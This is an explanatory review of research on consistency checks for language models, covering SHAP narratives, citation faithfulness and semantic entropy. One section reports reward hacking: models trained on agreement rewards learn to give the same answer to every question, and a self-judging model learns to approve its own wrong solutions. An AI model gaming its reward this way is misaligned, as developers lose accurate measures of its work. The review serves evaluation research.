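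A labelled sample should include errors as well as correct claims. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a mathematical model and finds that a detector trained only on true statements typically can't learn to recognize hallucinations. If its training also includes false statements labelled as false, detection becomes possible for a very broad class of cases. The result is theoretical, and the paper does not establish how many false examples a real detector would need.

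### What happens when developers optimize the score

So far the internal score has only been used to measure systems. When a developer also uses it to choose between texts or to train the system, it shifts the output toward copying predictions rather than correcting them, because copying a prediction always gets full marks and correcting one always lowers the score.

Choosing the draft that agrees best with the predictions can, by itself, make the text less accurate. In this example, System B writes four drafts for each garment, and the developer keeps the one that agrees best. For simplicity, the example treats each claim separately and assumes that the drafts are independent. System B corrects a wrong prediction 40% of the time, but the correction survives only if all four drafts make it, which happens about 2.6% of the time. Only 8 of the 120 corrections remain. The internal score improves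 from 14% to less than 1%, while the real error rate rises from 20% to about 29%. Real drafts from one model tend to resemble each other, so the error rate would probably rise less.

Afrin and Shihab give a general upper limit for this kind of selection when several judges score the drafts. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring of K drafts, its score overstates its quality on average by at most a fixed offset plus √(2v log K), where v reflects how widely the judges' average error varies between drafts. The result assumes that very large errors are rare. Going from 4 drafts to 64 raises the second term of the limit by about 73%. Adding judges reduces v only to the extent that their errors differ.

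Training can have a larger effect because it changes the system itself. If a developer rewarded System B for agreeing with its predictions, turning it into System A would raise its reward from 86% to 100% but lower its accuracy from 80% to 70%. The "lazy" decoder that Singh wanted to avoid would get a perfect score on his metric.

If training on the reward also changed the attribute predictor, the system could do even worse by predicting "black" for every garment and writing "black" in every listing. The listings would agree perfectly with the predictions, but neither would depend on the photographs.

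Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a model on maths problems without giving it the correct answers. The model answered each problem 32 times and earned a reward for every answer that matched its most common one. Accuracy on separate test problems roughly doubled at its peak, and on two of the three training sets this peak was as high as the one reached by training with correct answers. On the remaining set, accuracy began to fall after about 400 to 600 training steps, just as the reward jumped. The model had started writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

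Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving one answer to everything is an optimal strategy under a reward for agreement, since it guarantees a perfect score. The reward worked early in training because the most common answer was often right, but further training broke that connection. So a developer who measures how agreement relates to truth before training can't assume that the relation still holds afterwards.

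Such a reward seems to remain useful for longer when the model's answers are good to begin with. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested the same kind of reward on several models. Only models with extra mathematical training improved. A general model, Qwen2.5-3B, improved for a while on science questions and then collapsed after 500 steps. A small Llama model first failed under this reward, but learned from it after further training on mathematical text and worked examples of reasoning. This fits the arithmetic above, since rewarding agreement does less damage when most of what the system agrees with is true.

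Other scores that use only the outputs have produced similar results. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that was trained to answer questions about charts and rewarded only for the format of its answers. The reward rose 4.7-fold, but accuracy rose only 1.1-fold.

Training a system to be consistent can also hide errors that a consistency check would otherwise find. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers (probes) to judge statements using a model's activations. When the training included both statements in each pair of opposites, the probes seldom contradicted themselves. On three datasets, contradictions revealed only 5% to 39% of the errors that two of these probes shared. For probes trained on one statement from each pair, the range was 20% to 98%.

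A small amount of outside information can prevent the worst of this. Shafayat and colleagues suggest checking accuracy on a small set of labelled problems during training and stopping when it peaks. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was rewarded based on its own judgments of its solutions. With enough training, it learned to get a "yes" for wrong ones, so the reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. Giving the judge the correct answers for just 1% of the problems prevented this collapse.

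## When agreement with the model is the right thing to measure

Singh's listings describe garments, so a listing that repeats a wrong prediction is false. Other generated texts explain a model's decision, such as a letter written by a language model to explain why a bank's model rejected a loan application. If the bank's model rejected the applicant mainly because of the length of the loan, the letter should give that reason, even if the applicant would have repaid on time. A letter that gave a more sensible reason would be false, because the bank's model didn't use it.

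The case for internal checks is strongest when a person wants to contest a decision, because they need to know how the model reached it, mistakes included. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, point out that Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to such an explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, endorse the view that a faithful method should be able to explain any prediction, right or wrong, so evaluators shouldn't score explanations against the correct answers.

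In the formula e = p − c + s, a correction (c) makes a listing more accurate. But an explanation that "corrects" the model's reasons misreports them, so a check against the model should flag it.

### What a SHAP table contains

Researchers have developed such checks for explanation narratives, short texts that a language model writes from a SHAP table. SHAP divides one prediction among the features that went into it, such as the length of a loan or the applicant's savings. For each feature, it measures how much the prediction changes when that feature is added to each possible combination of the others, then takes a weighted average of the changes.

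Suppose a model estimates the chance that a player from a football team will be named Man of the Match, using only the team's goals and its attempts on goal. With neither feature, the model predicts 40%. With goals alone it predicts 54%, with attempts alone 36%, and with both 48%. Goals add 14 points if they come first and 12 if they come second, so their SHAP value is the average, +13 points. Attempts subtract 4 points if they come first and 6 if they come second, so theirs is −5. The 40% baseline and the two SHAP values add up to the prediction with both features (40 + 13 − 5 = 48).

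Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, give a similar example from a model with more features. Two rows of its table look like this:

| Feature | This team | Average | SHAP value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 2 | 1.3 | +0.134 | Raised the predicted chance |
| Attempts | 8 | 12.3 | −0.051 | Lowered it, by a smaller amount |

The table describes the model's calculation. It doesn't establish that shooting more often would have won anyone the award.

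### Checking a narrative against the table

The check that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues designed has three steps:

1. A language model receives the four most important features, with their SHAP values, and the predicted probability. It writes about ten sentences, including short suggestions for why each feature might have mattered.
2. A second language model, the extractor, reads the narrative without seeing the SHAP values. For each feature it records the rank (how important the narrative makes it), the sign (whether it raised or lowered the prediction) and the value, such as 2 goals.
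3. A simple rule compares these entries with the table and calculates the share of ranks, signs and values that match.

The rule skips values that the narrative doesn't mention. If the narrative swaps the importance of two features, it counts two rank errors.

In 2024 Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the extractor on 60 narratives. They shuffled the SHAP values among the features before GPT-4o wrote each narrative, then used the extractor to compare the narrative with the original table. The check flagged all 60, but this alone is weak evidence that the extractor works, because one that returned nonsense would also have disagreed with the table every time. The more informative test used 60 narratives written by the research team. The check flagged eight, of which seven contained real mistakes or ambiguous wording and one was a false alarm. The shuffling could change several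 ranks and signs at once, and one mismatch was enough to flag a narrative, so the shuffling test doesn't show how often the extractor would miss a single wrong sign.

A further experiment showed why explanations need such a check. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the order and the signs in the tables, so that scoring five goals might appear to lower a team's chances. The four language models tested saw only the reversed tables, yet between 15% and 31% of the signs in their narratives matched the original ones, compared with about 4% expected from their normal error rates. The models seem to have replaced implausible effects with plausible ones.

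The same thing happens with real tables. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a student whose lack of family support raised the predicted chance of passing. The narrative presented it as a disadvantage, which is more believable but wrong about the model.

### Revising narratives until they match

He and Martens built a system that uses the check to improve narratives. The extractor and the rule find the mismatches, a language model rewrites the narrative, and the cycle repeats. They started with 100 narratives about exam results, football awards, credit, diabetes and strokes. In the best design, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of narratives that failed the check fell from 30 to 6 after one rewrite and to 3 after two. The feedback in this design identified only which entries were wrong. Most of the other models did better when the feedback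 also included instructions for fixing the errors.

Adding another agent to make the text flow better undid most of the gain. With that agent, 28 narratives still failed after two rewrites. Some of its suggestions changed the apparent importance of similar features by grouping them, and others reversed an effect to fit common sense.

Optimizing this score is safer than optimizing Singh's, because the table comes from a separate calculation and the writer can't change it. But the writer can still exploit the kinds of mismatch that the extractor misses. He and Martens examined the narratives that failed, and found that some were arguably correct and the extractor had misread them. They did not examine the much larger number that passed, relying instead on the 2024 test, in which the extractor had missed nothing. The fall from 30 to 3 therefore covers only detected mismatches, and the number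 of missed ones is unknown.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the writer, a vote among five extractors left only one failing narrative in the best design. In four of the misreadings that remained across all designs, all five extractors were wrong, usually because words such as "slightly" and "marginally" didn't make the order of importance clear.

More expensive models tend to make fewer mistakes. Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models explain a prediction model's decisions to 400 people it had turned down for credit, a promotion or a law school place, or assigned to remedial classes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two most expensive models, gave the right sign for 98.6% of the top features, compared with 71.2% for GPT-4o-mini, one of the two small models. The extractor came from a different company than the models that wrote the narratives, and its output was fully correct for 94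 of the 100 narratives that the researchers checked by hand.

Most of the wrong signs presented a favourable feature as a reason for the rejection. In the data on promotions, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. Women were more likely to have that much experience, so the sign of the most important feature was right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

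The student data show how an accurate explanation can help someone challenge a decision. The hypothetical school assigned remedial classes to anyone with a predicted failure risk above 10%. In a third of the cases, all three of the top features pushed the prediction towards passing, which would have given the student a good reason to object. Two Mistral models sometimes described these features as risks, writing to students who had never failed a class that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

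### What a matching narrative leaves open

A narrative can match the table perfectly even when the prediction is wrong. In *NEURON*, Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) generated explanations for models that predict whether intensive-care patients with heart failure will die in hospital. The narratives mentioned features that carried 94% of the important features' SHAP weight. The model that best ranked patients by risk identified only 18% of those who died, and 44% of the patients it flagged survived. Another model identified 61% of the deaths, but 70% of the patients it flagged survived. A narrative for any of those survivors could list every reason for the prediction of death and receive a perfect score. Measuring how often this happens requires the patients' real outcomes. An evaluator can replace the predicted concepts with true ones to find out how much of a text's error comes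 from wrong predictions.

Even when the prediction is right, a narrative that matches the table can mislead the reader about the person's situation. For the student without family support, it is true that "the lack of family support raised the model's estimate." The sentence "Students do better without family support" is a claim about the world that the table doesn't support. The extractor could record the same rank, sign and value from both sentences, so both would pass.

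A narrative can also add a reason that the prediction model never used. Van den Bulck and colleagues told the language models that the prediction model had not used the students' health. Health still appeared in 28% of GPT-4o-mini's narratives for students in poor health, against 2% for the others, and nearly half of these mentions were claims that health affected the outcome. Such a narrative can still be right about the rank and sign of every top feature and describe the student's health correctly. The researchers found the problem by separately counting mentions of attributes the prediction model hadn't used.

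Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to check the added reasons using perplexity, which measures how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model. "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When the researchers edited 47 reasons to make them less sensible, perplexity rose for 42 of them. But it didn't rise consistently for the reasons that language models generated to explain the reversed tables, probably because those reasons sounded plausible. Low perplexity also doesn't show that a reason is true, because a familiar sentence can be false.

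Both sets of narrative tests also assume that the SHAP table describes the prediction model correctly. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have criticized SHAP on this point. A mistake in the table would carry over into every narrative that matched it.

### When a model explains its own answer

A SHAP table at least comes from a calculation on the prediction model. When a language model explains its own answer, there is usually no such table, so researchers test the explanation by changing the model's input. In one test, they insert a word into the question. If the answer changes but the explanation doesn't mention the new word, the explanation fails. In another, they add a mistake to the model's written reasoning. If the final answer stays the same, they conclude that the model wasn't using the reasoning.

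Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these tests measure only self-consistency at the level of outputs. A model could produce its answer in one way and its explanation in another, and the two could still agree. They consider self-consistency necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient.

To compare the tests, they ran eight of them and their own measure on 11 language models and five tasks. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much weaker model, always passed two of the tests and never passed three others. It rarely changes its answer however the researchers change the input, which some tests count as a pass and others as a failure.

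The tests examine different kinds of explanation, so one of them could be valid even though they disagree. But nobody has a set of explanations known to be faithful to check them against. Failing a test is also stronger evidence than passing one. If a user's hint changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention the hint, the explanation has omitted something that affected the model. But an explanation can pass just because the change had no effect on the model.

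Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares which parts of the input affect the answer and which affect the explanation. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the SHAP value of each input token (a word or part of a word) for the answer, and divide it by the sum of the absolute values for all the tokens.
2. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the results.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they have the same proportions and can fall to −1 if they point in opposite directions.

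If three words contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the explanation, CC-SHAP is about 0.46. On the sentence task, when the models explained their answers afterwards, CC-SHAP was −0.08 for the basic version of Mistral 7B and 0.18 for the chat version. Even the chat version therefore used the input quite differently for its answers and its explanations.

CC-SHAP doesn't require editing the inputs, and it uses more information about the model than just comparing the model's answers. Parcalabescu and Frank still classify it as a measure of self-consistency, because two outputs can depend on the same words for different reasons. It also doesn't measure whether the answer is correct.

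### Sources that support an answer and sources the model used

Citations raise a similar problem. Many systems retrieve passages, write an answer and cite the passages that supposedly support it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also influenced what the model wrote. For example, a model might write that Berlin is the capital of Germany because it learned this in training, then cite a retrieved passage that supports it. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and the reader can't tell, because a faithful model would have produced the same output.

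Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model trained to cite sources, and appended them to other passages. When they asked the questions again, the model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

The last figure is hard to interpret, since the model might have cited those passages again anyway. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) added the missing control by running the same test without the planted words. Qwen2.5-7B cited such passages somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time with the planted words and 100% of the time without them, so the high raw rate was not evidence of unfaithful citation. For relevant passages that the model hadn't cited before, the control rate was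 zero, and planting four words moved the citation in 9% to 15% of cases on Wikipedia-based questions. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. When "Heath Ledger plays the" was added to the end of a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for correct answers. These models' citations were no more faithful overall.

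In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) instead replaced a fact in the retrieved passages, usually a date, with a false one. If the model still gave the original date, it had answered from memory. This happened in 1.2% to 15.7% of the clear cases, depending on the model, and the four larger models attached citations to at least 89% of these answers. A standard automatic check of whether the passages supported each answer could not distinguish these answers from the rest. The models that used the passages repeated the false date, so in this test the answers that were faithful to their source were the wrong ones. The largest Qwen model sometimes gave both the date in the passage and the one it remembered, and said that the source seemed wrong.

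### Reporting what a text agrees with

An evaluator should say what the text agrees with and should not call agreement with a prediction factual accuracy. "The narratives gave the same sign as the SHAP table for 98.6% of the top features" is a clear way to report a result. Singh could have reported that 7.1% of descriptions contradicted a predicted attribute, which readers would be less likely to mistake for the share of descriptions that were false.

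A text that could be read as describing both the model and the world needs a separate score for each. *ProvenAI* (2026) separately scores whether the answer is correct, whether the cited documents match the known supporting ones, and whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations. A hospital using the heart-failure model that identified 18% of deaths would need to tell doctors both how closely the narratives follow the model's reasons and that 44% of the patients the model flags survive.

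## Repeated sampling and the errors a model repeats

The most common consistency check is to ask a model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ. It doesn't require a list of predicted attributes or a SHAP table. This assumes that a model repeats answers it has learned but varies its guesses, which is often true, but some models give the same wrong answer every time.

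### Sampling, grouping and scoring

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely word, and the result is called its greedy answer. Less likely words appear more often at higher temperatures.

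Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales developed SelfCheckGPT, one of two methods from 2023 that established the approach. It samples several responses to a query and scores how well they agree. *UHP Detection* (Ezzati, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways of scoring the agreement: how similar the sentences are, whether one response implies another, how often the responses use the same words, and whether they lead to the same answers to questions about their content.

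Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar developed semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning before scoring them:

1. The model answers the question several times, for example ten, at a temperature above 0.
2. A second model, trained to recognize when one sentence implies another, compares the answers. Two answers that imply each other go into the same group, so "Jon Fosse" and "The winner was Jon Fosse" count as one answer.
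3. A formula measures how widely the answers spread across the groups.

In its simplest form, the formula is

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If all the answers fall into one group, H is 0. It rises as the answers spread over more groups.

Suppose three models each answer ten times when asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The correct answer is Jon Fosse.

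| Model | Its ten answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| First | Fosse 4, Haruki Murakami 3, Annie Ernaux 2, Can Xue 1 | 1.85 bits |
| Second | Murakami 10 | 0 |
| Third | Fosse 10 | 0 |

The score correctly shows that the first model is unreliable on this question. The second and third models both get a perfect score, although one of them is always wrong. Better grouping would not distinguish them, because each model's answers already form a single group.

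The belief that consistent answers tend to be right is common, and Liang and colleagues call it the "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness" hypothesis in their survey. They exclude the relation between internal and external consistency from the survey, but other researchers have since measured how often the hypothesis fails.

### Errors that recur in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives with the same meaning every time it is asked the question. For each question that a model's greedy answer got wrong, they sampled 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They labelled the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and inconsistent otherwise.

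A model that gives the same answer in 15 samples might still answer differently in another. If it had a 5% chance per sample of giving some other answer, all 15 would still match the greedy answer 46% of the time (0.95 to the power of 15). The label therefore covers errors that a model always or nearly always repeats. A higher temperature would probably move some of these errors into the inconsistent group.

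Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science questions (SciQ) and trivia questions (TriviaQA). As the models got larger, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed at about the same level or rose slightly. The larger models therefore made fewer errors overall, but a larger share of their errors were self-consistent. All nine models date from 2024, so the counts are weak evidence of how often current models make either kind of error.

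Tan and colleagues tested detectors on the two kinds of error separately, using test sets built from the answers of four models. The errors in one set were all self-consistent, and those in the other were all inconsistent. The two sets had matching numbers of errors and matching numbers of correct answers. Each detector was scored by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

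The results for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions were typical:

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten sampled answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | How likely the model's own words were | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | The model's verdict on its own answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on trivia | The model's activations | 0.91 | 0.73 |
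| Probe trained on science questions | The model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy performed best on inconsistent errors and worst on self-consistent ones. Across the four models and two sets of questions, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

Scores below 0.5 are easy to explain. If every self-consistent error has an entropy of 0, no correct answer can have a lower one. At best the error ties with a correct answer, and if the correct answer varied at all, the error looks more reliable. The AUROC can't then exceed 0.5. (Two of the eight scores were slightly above 0.5, possibly because the model occasionally gave a different answer when sampled again.)

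Token probabilities did somewhat better because a model can repeat an answer without assigning its words a high probability. The probes did best, but they needed answers already labelled as right or wrong and lost accuracy on self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues improved the probes by adding the activations of a second model, since different models often repeat different errors.

The two AUROC figures for semantic entropy also show how the same detector can get worse when a model gets better. If q is the share of a model's errors that are self-consistent, and the correct answers are the same in both tests, the overall AUROC is

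(1 − q) × 0.88 + q × 0.46

This is 0.80 when q is 20% and 0.63 when q is 60%, even though the detector's performance on each kind of error is unchanged. A developer who validated the detector on an older model could therefore overestimate how well it works on a newer one.

Chauhan (2026) reports a similar decline in *DECK*. On trivia questions, the best of six consistency scores had an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama 3 8B but only about 0.65 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chauhan attributes the drop to a larger share of repeated, confident errors, which fits the formula. But other scores also performed worse, including those based on token probabilities and on other models' verdicts, so the stronger models' errors may also have been harder to detect in other ways.

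It isn't clear why models repeat errors. Tan and colleagues suggest the errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data, or from biases from later training on example answers, but they did not test either explanation.

### Rewording the question

Answers can also differ because the prompt changes. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, gave 16 models multiple-choice questions in several versions, for example with the options in a different order. They counted a model as consistent on a question if two randomly chosen versions had at least an 80% chance of producing the same answer.

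One medical question described a woman who was 28 weeks pregnant and might have Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B chose different drugs depending on the order of the options. Llama 3 8B Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary benchmark would record one wrong answer for each model. A doctor who asked twice could notice the first model's error but not the second's.

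Overall accuracy hid these differences too. On the medical benchmark Med-HALT, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both answered about 35% of the questions correctly, and rewording changed these averages by less than half a percentage point. But Llama 2 13B Chat changed its answer at least once on about 60% of the questions, compared with 31% for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

The share of errors a model repeats also depends on the questions. Models repeated most of their errors on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, while a much larger share changed with the prompt on Med-HALT. A consistency check that works well on obscure medical facts may therefore work badly on common myths, even for the same model.

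Ganesh and colleagues then asked whether four simple detectors respond to correctness or to consistency. One was based on SelfCheckGPT, and the other three used token probabilities or the model's activations. For each of the 16 models, they calculated a detector's average score on correct and on incorrect answers, and tested whether the two averages differed across models. They repeated the test for consistent and inconsistent answers. Four detectors and three main benchmarks gave 12 tests of each kind. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in 11 of the 12 consistency tests but only 6 of the 12 correctness tests.

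Ganesh and colleagues' results support the claim that the techniques track consistency more reliably than correctness, which is weaker than their conclusion that the techniques detect consistency, not correctness. Half of the tests showed a difference between right and wrong answers. On Wiki-FACTOR, a benchmark drawn from Wikipedia, the SelfCheckGPT variant separated right from wrong (p = 0.001) more clearly than consistent from inconsistent (p = 0.058). The tests also compare averages for whole models, so they don't show how well a detector sorts individual answers. Tan and colleagues' AUROC figures are better evidence on that, and they also suggest that consistency scores work mainly on errors that vary between samples.

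Consulting outside documents can change which errors a consistency check finds. When Ganesh and colleagues let models retrieve Wikipedia passages, accuracy improved, but some consistent errors became inconsistent because the search returned different passages for different wordings of the same question. This makes the system less predictable, but it also makes those errors easier to find by rewording the question.

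### A model that reads the eye chart the same way every time

A visual test shows how large the gap between consistency and accuracy can be. Opticians use the tumbling-E chart for patients who can't read Roman letters. It shows the letter E facing left, right, up or down, in rows of decreasing size, and the patient reports each direction. For *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) gave these charts to Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini through their ordinary chat interfaces. The models judged more than 50,000 symbols.

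On four of the tumbling-E charts, all 61 symbols faced the same way. A model counted as self-consistent on such a chart if it gave every symbol the same label. In its faster mode, Gemini was self-consistent in 96% of trials, yet its accuracy across all the tumbling-E charts was 43.0%. It read the right-facing chart well but correctly identified 11% of the symbols on the left-facing chart, 1.4% on the downward one and none on the upward one. When it was wrong, it usually answered "right", the direction an ordinary E faces.

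This is consistency within one response, which may be easier to achieve than consistency across separate samples. A model that detects that all the symbols match can output one direction 61 times. But some of the errors also recurred in separate conversations. Claude, in its faster mode, gave the same main direction for each uniform chart with both of the prompts that Wasif and colleagues used, and different people running the same test got the same result. It still read none of the upward symbols correctly and mostly reported them as facing down, an error that asking again would not have revealed.

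In the slower "thinking" modes, accuracy rose to 64.4% for Gemini and from 64.1% to 96.6% for Grok, but fell slightly for GPT, from 97.0% to 93.3%. Wasif and colleagues did not record the exact model versions in every session, so the rankings may not apply to any particular release, but the gap between consistency and accuracy doesn't depend on the rankings.

### What a contradiction shows

If two statements contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but statements that agree can all be wrong. Contradictions within a single text seem to be rare, which limits how many errors they can reveal. In *Seeing Clearly without Training*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 371 questions about satellite and aerial images and write out their reasoning. Three other models then judged the responses and labelled the kinds of error in them. Depending on the model, between 47%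 and 61% of responses contained a hallucination, but the judges found an internal inconsistency in only 0.3% to 3.8%. For GPT-4o, this works out at 176 responses with a hallucination and 1 with an inconsistency.

Most of the other errors concerned the image, such as an object that wasn't there or had the wrong colour. A model that mistakes a warehouse for a hangar can still write a coherent paragraph about the hangar. The judges may have missed some contradictions, but the procedure tended towards finding more of them, because a response received the label if any judge who found a hallucination in it also reported an inconsistency.

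A checker can find more contradictions by asking the model about its own text. Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, had vision-language models describe an image in detail, turned each claim into a short yes-or-no question, and asked the same model those questions. In one description, LLaVA-v1.5 placed a potted plant on the floor of a living room. When asked whether there was a potted plant in the image, it correctly answered "no".

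Han and colleagues suggest that short questions are easier because the model only has to look for one thing. In a long description, it is more likely to add objects that often appear in similar scenes, such as a plant in a living room. The short answers and the long description therefore don't share all their errors, even though they come from the same model and image.

They checked 100 short questions by hand for each of two models. The table gives the results for LLaVA-v1.5.

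| Kind of claim | "No" was correct | "Yes" was correct |
|---|---|---|
| An object is present | 94% | 97% |
| Objects stand in some relation | 77% | 74% |
| An object has some attribute | 80% | 82% |

When the model denied one of its own claims, the claim was a hallucination 77% to 94% of the time. This is much better evidence than a contradiction alone, because it shows that the claim was usually wrong rather than the denial. The figures are rough, because if the 100 questions were spread evenly over the six categories, each percentage would rest on only about 17 answers.

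A "yes" is less informative than a "no", because most of the claims would have been correct without any check. On two benchmarks that Han and colleagues used, about 92% and 75% of the objects that LLaVA-v1.5 mentioned were in the image. If the images were similar, a "yes" raised this share to 97%. For relations, a quarter of the claims that passed the check were false. Han and colleagues don't report what share of all the hallucinations received a "no", so the table doesn't show how many errors the check missed.

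### Training on contradictions

Han and colleagues also used the short answers for training, which could have encouraged consistency without improving accuracy. For each image or question, the model wrote three responses and then answered short questions about them. A standard training method then adjusted the model to favour responses with fewer "no" answers. The model judged every claim, although GPT-4 helped extract claims about attributes and relations from the text.

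Han and colleagues also checked the trained models against outside information and found fewer errors. On AMBER, a benchmark that compares descriptions with annotations of what is in each image, the share of LLaVA-v1.5's descriptions that contained a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 10.3% after training. The descriptions still mentioned almost as many of the annotated objects (50.2%, against 51.4% before), so the model did not improve simply by writing less.

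Here an internal signal produced an external improvement. One reason is probably that the signal was good to begin with, at least for objects. Another may be that Han and colleagues collected all the short answers before training started, so the model could not raise its reward by changing them. The maths model described earlier did this by learning to give one answer to nearly every question.

The same method helped a stronger model much less. It reduced the share of descriptions with hallucinations from 49.5% to 32.4% for LLaVA-NeXT, but only from 26.6% to 25.2% for Qwen2.5-VL. This may be because a larger share of the stronger model's remaining errors also appear in its short answers, but Han and colleagues did not test this.

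Training also lowered LLaVA-v1.5's accuracy on relations from 73.9% to 64.5% in AMBER's own yes-or-no questions, which cover objects, attributes and relations. The published precision and recall figures imply that the trained model answered "no" to these questions nearly twice as often as before. Answering "no" more often may also have improved its score on questions about whether an object is present, which rose from 71.5% to 91.7%, because the correct answer to all of those questions is "no". The results for descriptions are better evidence of improvement, since a model can't improve them just by saying "no" more often.

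### Combining consistency with other signals

A system can use confidence as well as consistency. *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes consistency, which compares at least two outputs, from confidence, which describes a single answer. A common measure of confidence is the probability the model assigned to the words in its answer.

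Chauhan combines the two in a grid of four kinds of error. The name DECK comes from their initials.

| | The wrong answer varies | The wrong answer repeats |
|---|---|---|
| High word probability | Drift: consistency checks can detect it | Entrenched: neither signal can detect it |
| Low word probability | Confabulation: both signals can detect it | Knotted: word probability can detect it |

Measuring a model's confidence as well as its consistency helps detect knotted errors, where the model keeps giving an answer to which it assigns a low probability. It doesn't help detect entrenched errors, which the model repeats with high confidence, as it does well-known facts. Chauhan argues that only a separate judge can detect entrenched errors, and only if its training differs enough that it hasn't learned the same mistakes.

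Chauhan tested the grid on Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, sampling five answers per question. One test used trivia about obscure people and things, where models should mostly be guessing. As expected, the largest group of answers (38% to 50%, depending on the model) was variable and low in probability. But for GPT-4o and Gemini, about 30% of answers were repeated and high in probability. For example, when asked for an obscure person's occupation, a model would sometimes give the same common answer, such as "politician", all five times, so a model can repeat a falsehood it hasn't specifically learned.

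The grid also depends on labels, because Chauhan set the thresholds for high and low scores where they best separated right answers from wrong ones in each set of 500. A developer without labelled answers could still calculate both scores but would not know where to set the thresholds. When Chauhan chose the thresholds on one part of the data and applied them to the rest, the share of answers in a category changed by up to 12 percentage points.

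Every kind of score fell to near chance on questions that have no answer. The models made up confident answers to about 90% of these. On GPT-4o, P(True), in which the model judges its own answer, dropped from an AUROC of 0.68 on trivia to 0.33. Chauhan attributes this to the models confidently repeating their inventions, but the evidence of repetition is good only for Llama, where 62% of the answers were repeated and high in probability. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the selected consistency score measured whether the answers matched word for word. It was zero for every question, so all the answers fell on the same side of the threshold whether or not they agreed in meaning. Chauhan recommends identifying unanswerable questions before scoring and having the system decline them.

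Ezzati and colleagues instead combine several kinds of consistency to predict whether a model's answer to a yes-or-no question about an image is wrong. They turn a question such as "Is there a cat in the image?" into two statements, "There is a cat" and "There is no cat", and ask the model whether each is true. They repeat this with ten slightly altered versions of the image and with paraphrases of both statements. A small classifier then makes the prediction using 14 numbers calculated from the answers, such as how often the model gave the same verdict on paraphrases of one statement.

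Testing a model on both a statement and its negation can reveal an error that a single consistency score misses. A model that answers "true" to every paraphrase of "There is a cat" looks completely consistent. If it also answers "true" to "There is no cat", its answers contradict each other, and it would probably answer "true" to any statement. Ezzati and colleagues found this pattern among the hallucinations of the model InstructBLIP.

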